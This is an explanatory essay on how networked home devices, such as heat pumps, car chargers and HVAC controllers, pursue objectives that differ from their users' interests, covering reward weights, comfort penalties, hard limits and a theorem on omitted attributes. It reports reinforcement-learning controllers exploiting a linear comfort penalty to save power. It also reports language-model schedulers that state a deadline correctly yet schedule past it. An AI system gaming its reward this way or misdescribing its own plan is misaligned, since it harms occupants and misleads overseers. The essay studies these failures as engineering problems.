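# When a Networked Device's Objective Differs from Its User's

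## What a networked device optimises, and for whom

A networked device is a machine with a controller and a data connection, such as a thermostat, heat pump, car charger or computer. Many now choose actions on people's behalf. The controller scores the outcome each possible action would bring and takes the action with the best score. If those scores rank outcomes differently from how the user would, the device can work perfectly and still do something nobody in the house would have chosen.

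A household has a heat pump that draws 2 kW, a car charger that draws up to 1.5 kW and a desktop computer that draws 0.3 kW. Together they can draw 3.8 kW. On a cold evening when electricity is short, the grid operator sends a signal that limits the three devices to a combined 1.5 kW for two hours. The heat pump stops and the computer shuts down with a half-written letter open, but the car keeps charging. Every device has worked as designed. Why does the car keep charging while the other two devices stop, and whose interests does that serve?

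A device's *objective*, or objective function, is the rule it uses to score outcomes and choose among actions. The *user's utility* is how good each outcome is for the person the device is meant to serve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose the controller in this house scores the evening by the energy that reaches the car. That energy is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in an objective in place of what people care about, here a car that is ready in the morning. The heat pump cannot run at 2 kW under a limit of 1.5 kW, so the controller has two sensible plans left. It can run the charger at full power and cut off the computer, which puts 3.0 kWh into the car over the two hours. Or it can turn the charger down to 1.2 kW and leave the computer on, which puts in 2.4 kWh. The first plan scores higher, so the controller cuts off the computer. The person using the computer would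 happily have given up 0.6 kWh, roughly three kilometres of driving, to keep it on.

This is an *objective mismatch*, a difference between the device's objective and the user's utility that changes which action the device chooses in some situation. Let J(a, s) be the device's score for action a in situation s, and U(a, s) the user's utility for the result. There is a mismatch if, in some situation that can arise, the action with the highest J is not among those with the highest U. An objective that is always twice the user's utility creates no mismatch, because doubling doesn't change the order of the actions. A controller whose objective has no term for the computer causes no trouble on evenings with power to spare, so the mismatch can go unnoticed for years.

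Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a similar definition for robots. They call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it but not the true goal. For example, a robot asked for a cup of tea could use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. Their test is harder to pass because a goal fails if such a plan exists, even if the robot isn't about to choose it.

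The obvious way to fix the computer's objective is to add a term for its work and give that term a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts against the other terms. Somebody has to choose the weight, usually in advance. Jantsch, Anzanpour and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Dynamic Goal Management for IoT Systems*, point out that a single balance among goals, fixed at design time, cannot take account of information that exists only while the system runs. For the computer, that information includes whether anyone is at the keyboard on a given night.

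The heating, by contrast, stopped because the 1.5 kW limit, which came from outside the house, ruled it out. A *principal* is a party whose interests a device acts for, and this house has at least two, the household and the grid operator. Electricity companies openly seek this role. *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat* (Roepel, 2026) describes the discounts they hope will persuade customers to hand over some control of their air conditioning at peak hours. Such arrangements are a form of demand response, which means changing electricity use, often by remote signal, when supply is short or expensive. A thermostat may also optimise for more than comfort when there is no emergency. *Apple and Schneider's new smart thermostat could help cut your electric bill* (Lewis, 2026) describes one that can shift energy use to cheaper, cleaner hours. None of this is a mismatch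 in itself. A householder who took the discount may think it worth two cool hours, in which case only the computer failed to do what she wanted.

### Four kinds of device

The objective does not always sit inside the machine, and its location decides where to look when the machine does something odd.

The simplest devices follow a fixed rule. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 °C and off at 21 °C, without scoring the result. The designers' goal is, in the words of Jantsch and colleagues, "implicitly coded in the rules". A midnight timer on the car charger works the same way. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* that rules are easy to read and install but hard to adapt when prices, weather or habits change. They simulated a week of British half-hourly prices for a house with a washing machine, a dishwasher and a 7.4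 kW car charger, about five times as powerful as the one in the example household. Starting everything at midnight cost £51.27 over the week. Using a program that searched the published prices for the cheapest schedule cost £24.62.

That program is an optimiser, so its score is written down. Jonah and colleagues print the fullest version of theirs. It divides the day into 48 half-hour slots. For each slot, the program multiplies the energy the house buys by the price in that slot, then subtracts 5p for every kilowatt-hour of solar power the house sells. It looks for the schedule with the lowest total over the day. However much money it saves, a schedule must run each appliance once by its deadline and keep the appliances' combined power under a cap. Heating controllers often repeat the exercise through the day with fresh forecasts, a method called model predictive control. A written score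 is useful because anyone can see what it leaves out. The paper lists comfort, noise, habit and trust among the things its score does not fully capture. For example, if a dishwasher wakes a baby at three in the morning, the score counts only the price of the electricity.

A controller that learns also has a written score, but the score is used during training. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a controller by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The household receives the resulting policy, which is a mapping from what the controller observes to what it does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the idea that a policy pursues its reward as an assumption that needs examining, and states that a theory able to predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Suppose engineers trained a heating controller in a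 home where everyone left at eight. "Let the house cool when it is empty" and "let the house cool at eight" would have earned the same reward there, so the controller could have learned either rule. If somebody later stayed home with flu, the second rule would let the house cool around them.

The newest kind is an assistant driven by a language model, which takes instructions in ordinary words. Home energy systems usually make residents state their preferences as schedules, set points, modes, numerical weights or rules, and *Energy Vision--Language--Action* (2026) observes that people do not naturally describe their aims that way. In most of the language systems it discusses, the model only turns the request into a command or a setting, and an ordinary controller does the rest. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) proposed letting language models manage the whole process from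 request to device schedule, and reported that no existing home system did this.

Jonah and colleagues tested five models in that larger role. On ordinary days, with structured commands for the appliances, the typical schedule cost the same as the optimiser's or within a hundredth of a percent of it. The models' performance diverged when a cheap schedule conflicted with a firm condition. GPT-4o-mini exceeded a 9 kW household power cap in every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In one test with no time to spare, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both stated the 06:30 deadline correctly, then set a start time half an hour too late. Stronger models have appeared since, so the failure rates will date quickly. The late start times are more useful here because they show that an assistant's explanation is poor evidence of its objective, so one has to look at the schedule.

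### Whether a thermostat has a utility function

A fixed-rule thermostat, which scores nothing, may not have an objective at all. In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome or, in the version that *Math for AI safety* uses, to each trajectory, meaning a whole course of events. An agent then picks the policy with the highest expected number. This picture rests on a classic theorem about preferences among lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes. The theorem has four conditions: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, tiny changes in probability never reverse them abruptly, and mixing the same third lottery into both options in equal proportion doesn't change which one it prefers. Any agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. A thermostat does one thing below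 20 °C and another above 21 °C, and it is hard to say what its preferences among lotteries would be.

One school replies that the thermostat has a utility function anyway, because everything does. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the thermostat switches exactly as it actually does, and 0 to every other history, so the thermostat always maximises it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves a more careful version of this claim, that for any deterministic behaviour, there is some pairing of a goal with a description of the environment that makes that behaviour the only optimal one.

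The proof is sound but of little use. To write the one-line utility function for a thermostat, one must already know what the thermostat does in every case, so the function adds no information. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes the same point with a more extreme example, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Any behaviour maximises this function, so describing a device as maximising it is never false but yields no "non-vacuous predictions".

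So the description is justified only if it helps predict behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways to describe a system: as a table of inputs and outputs, or as something that pursues a goal. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen, and the observer starts at even odds and updates by Bayes' rule. The thermostat, an example they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, sits "on the knife edge", because "start heating if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. By contrast, the inner workings of a go-playing network are a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at go takes a few words to state. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly rates a utility function by how much better than chance it predicts what a system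 does. As the paper acknowledges, a system that reliably does the worst thing by some utility function can rate as highly as one that reliably does the best.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that decides whether a rule or a goal better describes a thermostat. If the heater were altered to cool the room, a thermostat with the goal "keep the room near 20 °C" would stop switching it on when the room was cold. A real thermostat would keep switching it on, as the rule predicts, and the room would get colder. The paper counts a system as an agent only if it would change its behaviour once its actions began to have different effects. A thermostat alone fails this test, but the thermostat together with its design process passes, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built something else. The paper likewise counts the training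 process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

The test also works on the car charger. If the electricity company moves its cheap hours from the night to the early afternoon, a timer set for midnight still charges at midnight, while an optimiser that reads the tariff switches to the afternoon. The claim that the optimiser's objective is the lowest bill predicts this switch, and the prediction could have failed. The same claim about the timer is really about the person who set it.

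From here on, a device's *objective* means a score that its controller computes, or one that lets us correctly predict what the device will do in untested situations. If a device only follows a fixed rule or a finished policy, the objective belongs to the device together with the design, settings or training behind it. The word implies nothing about desires or experience, and we use *utility* only for people.

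### Mismatch, fault, attack and false belief

When a house is cold, the cause is usually unrelated to any device's objective. If the heat pump's compressor seizes, for example, the house will be cold whatever the heat pump is optimising.

Software can also fail in ways that serve neither the user nor the manufacturer. An update to Nest thermostats in December 2015 drained their batteries until they switched off, and a New York Times writer, Nick Bilton, woke to a cold home. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) reports that the company's co-founder confirmed the fault, which had stayed hidden until January. In September 2026, an erroneous Samsung update broke thousands of owners' smart refrigerators in South Korea days before a major holiday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's disastrous firmware update bricks refrigerators ahead of South Korean holiday*.

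In an attack, the device carries out commands from somebody who has no right to give them. For example, a stranger gets into the heat pump's online account and turns the heating off. Gaining access may not take much skill. Tom's Hardware mentions a user who accidentally gained control of more than 6,700 robot vacuums.

A false belief is the easiest of these to confuse with a mismatch, because the device has the right objective but acts on wrong information. If the desktop computer is under the thermostat, its warm exhaust can bring the sensor to 21 °C while the rest of the room is at 17 °C, and the heating stays off. Inaccurate forecasts can cause the same problem. When Jonah and colleagues gave their scheduler solar forecasts that were 10% too high, the day's electricity cost £4.73 instead of £4.48, because appliances ran when there was less solar power than forecast. With forecasts 10%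 too low, it cost £4.52.

The objective is the problem if the device would still do the same thing, and the user would still want something else, after someone had replaced any broken part, corrected any faulty code, locked out any intruder and given the controller true readings. On the cold evening, the computer would stay switched off even after all four repairs.

The categories do overlap. A programmer who types a plus instead of a minus in the score creates both a software fault and a mismatch. A mismatch can also come from people's false beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan think this is a main cause, because people misjudge what the machine can do and how it will go about a task, so they ask for the wrong thing. The user may be unable to tell which problem she has. Avdic and Vermeulen (2019), in *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers*, interviewed a man whose speaker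 turned on his lights while he was on holiday. He could see on his phone that the lights were on but could do nothing about it, and they stayed on for a week. The phone would have shown the same thing whether the cause was a misheard sound, a bug or an intruder.

A network connection lets remote parties change or limit a device's objective long after the device is installed. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) describes a thermostat that displayed a warning that the woman could not lower the temperature while the local grid faced high demand. A connection also lets many devices act together. If one heat pump cuts its power use by 2 kW on a cold evening, the same cut across a hundred thousand homes totals 200 MW.

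## How comfort and cost become a single score

A heating controller has to weigh electricity use, measured in kilowatt-hours, against how cold the rooms are, measured in degrees. It can pick a best action only when both are on one scale. Designers usually combine the two in a weighted sum of the electricity used and the degrees outside a *comfort band*, the range of temperatures that the objective treats as causing the occupants no discomfort.

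Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained controllers this way for a simulated group of houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) The model has eight zones, each with its own temperature, that share one outdoor heating and cooling unit. Every ten minutes the controller chose new set points for every zone and received this reward:

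r = −ω · λE · P − (1 − ω) · λT · [c(T1) + c(T2) + … + c(T8)]

- P is the power that the heating and cooling system draws at that moment.
- T1 to T8 are the air temperatures in the eight zones.
- c(T) is the discomfort penalty. It is 0 between 20 and 26 °C, 20 − T below the band and T − 26 above it, so a zone at 18.5 °C has a penalty of 1.5.
- ω is the weight on energy, a number from 0 to 1. Comfort gets the rest, 1 − ω.
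- λE and λT are scaling constants that bring power and degrees to comparable sizes.

Both terms are negative because training pushes the reward up. The best possible score is zero, for a comfortable house that uses no power.

Only the relative weight of the two terms affects which action scores highest. One degree outside the band carries the same penalty as (1 − ω)λT ÷ ωλE units of power. If ω is 0.5, both scaling constants are 1 and power is in kilowatts, a *degree-hour*, which is one degree outside the band for one hour, is penalized as much as 1 kWh. With power in watts and the same constants, a degree-hour is penalized only as much as 1 Wh, a thousandth of the energy. "Equal weights" therefore means little without knowing the scaling. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) describe 0.5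 as a complete balance between comfort and power, but they also say they chose their scaling constants empirically.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives a version of the energy term that multiplies power by the current electricity price and the length of the time step. The term is then the cost of the electricity used, and the ratio of the weights works as a price for discomfort, in dollars per degree-hour.

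### The price of a cold hour

On a winter evening, skipping one hour of heating with the household's 2 kW heat pump saves 2 kWh. The rooms drop below the band and take time to recover, for a total shortfall of 1.5 degree-hours. The manufacturer has set the price of a degree-hour at $0.60, so the device scores the lost comfort at $0.90. Skipping the hour gives a better score once 2 kWh cost more than $0.90, so the device stops heating when electricity costs more than $0.45 per kWh.

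The household has a newborn and would price a degree-hour at $3.00. For them the same cold hour costs $4.50, and they would stop heating only if the price rose above $2.25 per kWh.

| Price per kWh | Saving from skipping the hour | Device's action | Household's choice | Household's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.40 | heat | heat | none |
| $0.50 | $1.00 | stop | heat | $3.50 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | stop | heat | $2.50 |
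| $2.50 | $5.00 | stop | stop | none |

When electricity costs 20 cents, the device does what the family wants. It would do the same if its price for a degree-hour were $3.00 or $30, so no one could tell from a year of records at ordinary electricity prices that the manufacturer had set it at $0.60. The mismatch shows only when the grid is strained and electricity rises above $0.45.

A modest price spike does this family more harm per hour than a severe one, and the harm is greatest just above the price at which the device switches. At $0.46, the family saves 92 cents and loses $4.50 worth of comfort. At $2.20, they save $4.40, which almost makes up for the lost comfort.

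The device can also make the opposite error. When the family is away for the weekend, a cool house does them no harm unless the pipes freeze, but the device keeps heating whenever the price is below $0.45.

### Linear, threshold and occupancy-dependent penalties

The Moroccan formula uses a linear penalty, so two degrees outside the band for one hour counts the same as one degree for two hours. Ziadi and colleagues chose it because the penalty changes smoothly with temperature, which gives the training algorithm a signal to follow even when a zone is far from comfortable.

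A threshold penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score whenever the temperature is outside the comfort band. Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, used one for a simulated car. The comfort score was 0 when the temperature felt by the passenger was within 1 °C of 24 °C, and −1 otherwise. They set the energy weight so that one percentage point more time in comfort offset 300 W of power use, which is easy to explain to a car buyer. Over 200 starting conditions, the learned controller kept passengers comfortable 67% of the time, using an average of 0.77 kW. The best hand-written controller did so 55% of the time, using 0.88 kW.

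A threshold penalty works poorly when the heat pump cannot reach the target temperature. Suppose the target is 20 °C, but on a very cold night the heat pump can only hold the house at 17 °C or let it fall to 14 °C. A linear penalty is twice as large at 14 °C, six degrees below the target, as at 17 °C, three degrees below, so the extra heating may be worth its cost. A threshold penalty is the same at both temperatures, so the controller chooses the cheaper plan and lets the house fall to 14 °C.

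Other designs use a nonlinear comfort penalty. *Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source program for training building controllers in simulation, which offers an exponential penalty. Under this option, one hour at four degrees outside the comfort band is penalised more than four hours at one degree outside it. Manjavacas and colleagues used the linear form in their own comparison, on the grounds that the exponential one favours temperature over power.

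Sinergym can also vary the weight on discomfort with the building's occupancy, which would solve the problem of the family's empty weekend. The Moroccan formula has no such term, so a degree outside the band counts the same at eleven in the morning, when a fifth of the simulated residents are at home, as at midnight, when all of them are. But to use occupancy, the controller must know who is there. If it relies on a motion sensor, it can mistake a sleeping baby's room for an empty one and give each degree-hour of discomfort less weight just when the family would want the weight highest.

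*A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) describes a controller that set the temperature of the air a central unit sends through a three-storey campus building. The comfort reward was 1 when this temperature matched the building's average preferred set point. It fell to 0.5 at a difference of 1 °F and to 0.09 at 10 °F, then dropped below −10 for anything larger. The first degree of difference therefore lowered the reward more than the next nine combined. Within the 10 °F limit, the reward was only slightly higher at a difference of 5 °F than at 9 °F, which left the controller free to look for energy savings in that range.

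### Comfort for an average person

The campus building has offices, classrooms, a gymnasium and a cafeteria. An average of the temperatures people prefer in these areas may not suit any of the areas, although each has separate units that adjust the air further. Comfort models have a similar problem because they describe a typical person, who may differ from the people the device serves.

People also feel the temperature of the walls and windows, which a band of air temperatures leaves out. Brusey and colleagues used a measure called equivalent temperature, which in still air is the average of the air temperature and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces. By that measure, a room with air at 20 °C and surfaces at 14 °C feels like 17 °C, but the Moroccan formula would give it a penalty of zero.

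The best-known comfort model is the *predicted mean vote*, which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger set out in 1970. It uses air temperature, radiant temperature from the surroundings, air speed, humidity, clothing and how hard the body is working to predict the average vote a large group of people would give on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). A prediction of 0 doesn't mean everyone is content, since a room where half the people vote −1 and half +1 also averages 0.

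Ziadi and colleagues left this model out because their test site lacks the sensors it needs. Clothing and activity are even harder to measure, so designers tend to assume values for them. Brusey and colleagues assumed that every passenger wore long trousers and a short-sleeved shirt. They also point out that comfort models differ in which inputs matter, and generally leave out personal preference, fever and the heat a person brings in from outside.

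Some designs move the band with the weather instead. The review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues gives a rule that centres it on 17.8 °C plus 0.31 times the recent average outdoor temperature. The centre is 20.9 °C when that average is 10 °C, and about 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C. The rule allows for people getting used to the season, but every household in the same weather gets the same centre.

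With a better comfort model, the controller could estimate more accurately how cold the room feels to the family with the newborn. But a cold hour matters five times as much to them as the manufacturer assumed, and the controller would not account for that unless the device learned it from the occupants.

### Experiments that varied the weight

Brusey and colleagues retrained their car controller with 16 different weights. Comfort and energy use mostly rose together as the weight shifted towards comfort. At some weights the trend reversed, which they took as a sign that training had not found the best policy for those weights.

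In a broader test in 2024, Manjavacas and colleagues simulated a 464 m² office and a 491 m² data centre, each in the weather of Arizona, New York and Washington state. The controllers adjusted the set points every 15 minutes and trained on 20 simulated years. For each building, the researchers took the algorithm that had performed best in an earlier round, soft actor-critic (SAC) for the office and TD3 for the data centre, and trained it with comfort weights of 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

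More weight on comfort generally meant less time outside the band and more power. Comfort improved most between weights of 25% and 50%, with smaller gains after that. In two of the six combinations of building and climate, comfort was slightly worse at 100% than at 75%. For the office in Arizona, the researchers also tried 95, 97 and 99%, and the results differed by hundredths. They concluded that the controller had reached a limit that no weight could overcome. In the cool-climate office, however, comfort improved with hardly any extra power.

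Based on the reward, they judged 50% the best setting for the data centre in every climate. That judgement is partly circular because any reward figure already includes a weight. It cannot show which weight the people who pay for the building or work in it would choose.

In the same study, a controller earned a better reward than a simple rule-based one by allowing small, frequent comfort violations. At a weight of 50%, the TD3 controller in the Arizona data centre let the temperature leave the 18 to 27 °C band 14.9% of the time, compared with 0.003% for the rule-based controller, but cut average power from 25.6 kW to 24.0 kW, about 6%. The paper describes the higher violation as "ultimately profitable for the agent". In the cool climate, the controller spent 29.9% of the time outside the band and saved a similar share of power.

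The linear penalty for discomfort explains this behaviour. It starts from zero at the edge of the band, so the penalty for being a tenth of a degree too warm is almost nothing. If running slightly outside the band saves more than that penalty, the controller does it all year. A threshold penalty would have applied in full from the first hundredth of a degree.

Whether it matters that the temperature left the band depends on what the band was for. In Arizona the temperature never exceeded the upper limit by as much as 0.7 °C. If 27 °C was a round number from a guideline, the owner may be happy with the saving. If the equipment needed the room to stay below 27 °C, the owner would not have wanted the controller to exceed the limit for any saving. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues later trained three controllers for the same data centre model and found that all of them let temperatures run closer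 to the comfort limit than simpler controllers did. They argue that the share of time outside the band can mislead, because a long, slight violation is often better than a short, severe one, so they prefer to measure the average size of the violation.

The comfort band can also produce violations that nobody would notice. In the office, the band was 20 to 23.5 °C until the end of May and 23 to 26 °C from June. A room at 22 °C was therefore within the band on 31 May and 1 °C below it the next morning. The SAC controller adapted poorly to the change and usually kept the office below the new minimum through the summer.

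The 2026 Moroccan study shows how much factors other than the weights affect the result, although it did not test a range of weights. Ziadi and colleagues trained two algorithms, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the formula at the start of this section and compared both with a rule-based controller over a simulated year.

| Controller | Energy in the year | Time with any zone outside 20–26 °C | Degree-hours in the median zone |
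|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% | not stated |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% | 615 |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% | 4,513 |

Ziadi and colleagues attribute the gap between PPO and SAC to how the algorithms train. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, which they say makes it cautious. SAC rewards exploration, which they say takes it close to the comfort limits. The paper does not state the ω used in these runs, but the results imply a price for comfort. PPO used about 260 kWh more per zone than SAC and avoided about 3,900 degree-hours in the median zone, or roughly 15 degree-hours for each extra kilowatt-hour. At 20 cents per kWh, avoiding a degree-hour cost little more than a cent. Even with discomfort priced at $0.60, PPO's result should have scored far better than SAC's, so the written weight is a poor guide to how a trained controller will behave.

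The comparison with the rule-based controller is less informative because that controller lets rooms drift to 18 °C or 27 °C when it classes them as unoccupied. Both temperatures lie outside the band, so some of its violations may be by design, to save energy. Ziadi and colleagues also expect smaller gains against a well-tuned conventional optimiser.

Discomfort under SAC was unevenly spread. One small zone, with eight people in 16 m², accumulated 10,713 degree-hours. At least one zone was outside the band for 37.8% of the year, or about 3,300 hours, so this zone must have averaged at least 3.2 °C outside the band when it was uncomfortable. The formula adds up discomfort across zones without counting the people in them, so the most crowded zone gets the same weight as any other. It also gives one zone that is eight degrees too hot the same score as eight zones that are each one degree too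 hot.

### Moving a weight to another building

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues warn that weights transfer poorly between settings. A learning controller maximises the reward exactly as written, so it has a problem that engineers had already met with weighted costs in model predictive control.

The scaling constants are one reason. Suppose engineers tune a score for the Arizona data centre so that 25 kW of power and one degree outside the temperature band each count as 1. They then install it, with equal weights, in a house with a 2 kW heat pump. Skipping an hour of heating there gains 0.08 for the power saved and loses 1.5 for the drop in comfort, so the controller will never do it. Energy use has almost no effect on the score in the house, although the same score balanced energy and comfort in the data centre.

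The length of the time step can also affect the balance between cost and comfort. In the review's version with an electricity price, the cost term covers the whole step, while the discomfort term counts the degrees once per step. Moving from 10-minute to 15-minute steps therefore reduces the number of discomfort penalties from six an hour to four, which lowers the penalty for each degree-hour by a third even if the weights stay the same.

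A price in dollars per degree-hour avoids both problems because it describes the occupants, not the machinery. A well-insulated house with the same price would lose fewer degree-hours when the heating stopped. One family's price still cannot be applied to another, as the newborn's household shows.

### Hard limits outside the score

Some requirements should not be traded off against anything else. A designer can take such a requirement out of the score and make it a hard limit, which the controller must meet no matter how much breaking it would improve the score. The deadlines and power cap in the home scheduler of Jonah and colleagues are hard limits.

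Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a learning controller for a ventilation unit whose score measures only how far the room is from 22 °C. Separate logic overrides any command that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. The score therefore needs one fewer weight, and enforcing the carbon dioxide limit no longer depends on what the controller has learned.

Suppose the family sets a minimum of 18 °C in the baby's bedroom. At $1.00 per kWh, the device still wrongly stops heating between 18 and 20 °C, because it values a degree-hour in that range at $0.60. Once the bedroom falls to 18 °C, the heating comes back on whatever the price. The minimum limits the damage a wrong weight can do, though it doesn't correct the weight. But at $50 per kWh, the device would spend $100 an hour to hold the room at 18 °C.

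A system can keep to a limit only if its equipment is capable of it. The same review describes a building where a rule fully opened the ventilation damper once carbon dioxide passed 900 parts per million, to stay below a Danish workplace threshold of 1,000. The level still briefly reached 1,046, because the damper was already fully open.

A protective layer that quietly corrects every dangerous command can also make training harder, because the learning controller gets little information about which commands were dangerous. The review describes an energy storage system whose designers met this problem and added a penalty to the reward while keeping the protective layer. The penalty helps the controller learn to stay away from the limit, and the layer enforces the limit when the controller fails.

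Ziadi and colleagues instead trained the controller first and then tried to prove that it would stay in the band. Their proof puts a bound of just under 1 °C on how far the temperature could stray between the situations in the simulation data. To get this bound, they retrained PPO with ω at 0.01, which puts 99% of the weight on comfort. They report that higher energy weights make the policy explore more aggressively near the edges of the band, so certification requires a weight that favours comfort. With the retrained controller, all eight zones stayed between 20 and 26 °C for the whole simulated year.

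That result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The theorem requires the recorded temperatures to stay about a degree inside each limit, between 21 and 25 °C, but the paper reports only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The bound also depends on constants estimated from simulation data. The paper gives no energy figure for the retrained controller, so we don't know how much energy the guarantee adds.

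Hard limits can also conflict. On the cold evening described earlier, the grid operator's two-hour power limit keeps the heat pump off. If the bedroom is already at 18 °C, no action satisfies both the power limit and the family's minimum. An optimiser given both conditions will report that no solution exists. The system then follows its programmed fallback, which might repeat the last command, switch everything off or drop one of the limits.

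The controller can sometimes avoid the conflict if it knows about the two hours in advance. If the bedroom loses 1 °C an hour without heat, the controller can meet both limits by heating it to 20 °C beforehand. Without advance notice, somebody has to decide which limit to break.

One common method lets the controller break each limit at a very high penalty. The controller then compares, say, $1,000 for each kilowatt over the power limit with $1,000 for each degree-hour below 18 °C. It can always choose an action this way, but the ratio of the two penalties is again a weight, and it is easy to set carelessly because nobody expects it to be used.

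The other method ranks the limits. The controller meets the higher one first and then comes as close as it can to meeting the lower one. The ranking is easier to read than a pair of large numbers, but it allows no trade-off between the limits. If the power limit ranked higher, the controller would let the bedroom fall to 10 °C rather than exceed that limit by 50 W.

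## How an incomplete objective produces unexpected actions

If a device's objective puts too little weight on something people care about, the device will devote too few resources to it. If the objective leaves that thing out entirely, the device may also take away resources that were already going to it.

Suppose a house has 10 units of energy a day to divide between heating, h, and ventilation, v. The user's utility is √h + √v, so she values both, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The device's objective is only √h. It starts with 2 units on heating and 8 on ventilation, and moves energy from one to the other whenever that raises √h.

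| Heating h | Ventilation v | Device's score √h | User's utility √h + √v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The score rises at every step, but the user's utility rises only until the split is even, then falls, and ends lower than it started. The device turns off the fans because the energy they use would score more as heat, not because the objective penalizes ventilation. If the fans ran on a separate supply, the device would gain nothing by turning them off, and leaving ventilation out of the objective would do no harm.

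Someone who tested the device only while it moved from 2 units of heating to 5 would see the score and the user's utility rise together. Utility then falls by 0.23 as heating increases from 5 to 8 units, and by another 1.08 from 8 to 10.

Even a term that gave ventilation half its proper weight would prevent most of the loss. With a score of √h + ½√v, the device would settle at h = 8 and v = 2, and the user would get 95% of the best possible utility, compared with 71% when the score has no term for ventilation.

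*Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) describes a simulated controller with a similar gap. The controller sets the heating temperature, cooling temperature and ventilation intensity, but its reward consists only of an energy term and a thermal-discomfort term. In winter, the heating must warm any fresh air that comes in, so less ventilation should score better. However, the controller can't turn ventilation off because the designers limited it to intensities between 0.3 and 0.5.

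### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective does harm in general. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. The user's utility is continuous and rises with every one of them.
- The attributes share a limited resource. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute.
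- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The device's objective rises with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L.
- The device changes the state gradually and in the end gets as close as it can to the highest possible score.

The first result is that if the state settles down, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lower bound. If ventilation were still above its minimum, the device could raise its score by cutting ventilation slightly and using the freed energy for heating, so that state could not have been the highest-scoring one.

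An attribute at its minimum isn't always disastrous, so the main theorem adds a condition. For any chosen level of utility, however low, a state is acceptable if it satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 and gives the user at least that much utility. The condition is that, for every such level, the acceptable states form a *compact* set, which here means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Under this condition, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually brings the user's utility down to the chosen level or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without the condition.

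The proof uses the same exchange. The acceptable states form a compact set, and a continuous score has a maximum on a compact set, so some acceptable state has the highest acceptable score. From that state, the device can raise its score further by taking a little more from the unmentioned attribute and adding to a mentioned one. The new state cannot be acceptable, because its score is above the highest acceptable score. The device therefore has to leave the acceptable states to approach its best possible score.

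Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem predicts harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the heating example, ventilation cannot go below zero, so the device's final plan never leaves the user with a utility below 3.16. If the house had started with 2 units on heating, 2 on ventilation and 6 unspent, the device would have helped her by raising her utility from 2.83 to 3.16, though that is still well below the maximum of 4.47.

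Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although a bad proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the user worse off than she started. The house that starts at 2 and 8 meets the condition, because its utility is 4.24 and no plan without ventilation gives more than 3.16, but the house with 6 unspent units does not. A household can check the condition without numbers by asking whether perfect heating would make up for having no ventilation.

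### Which assumptions a home meets

NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions a concern about how far the paper's results apply to current real-world settings. A home fits some of the paper's assumptions well and others badly.

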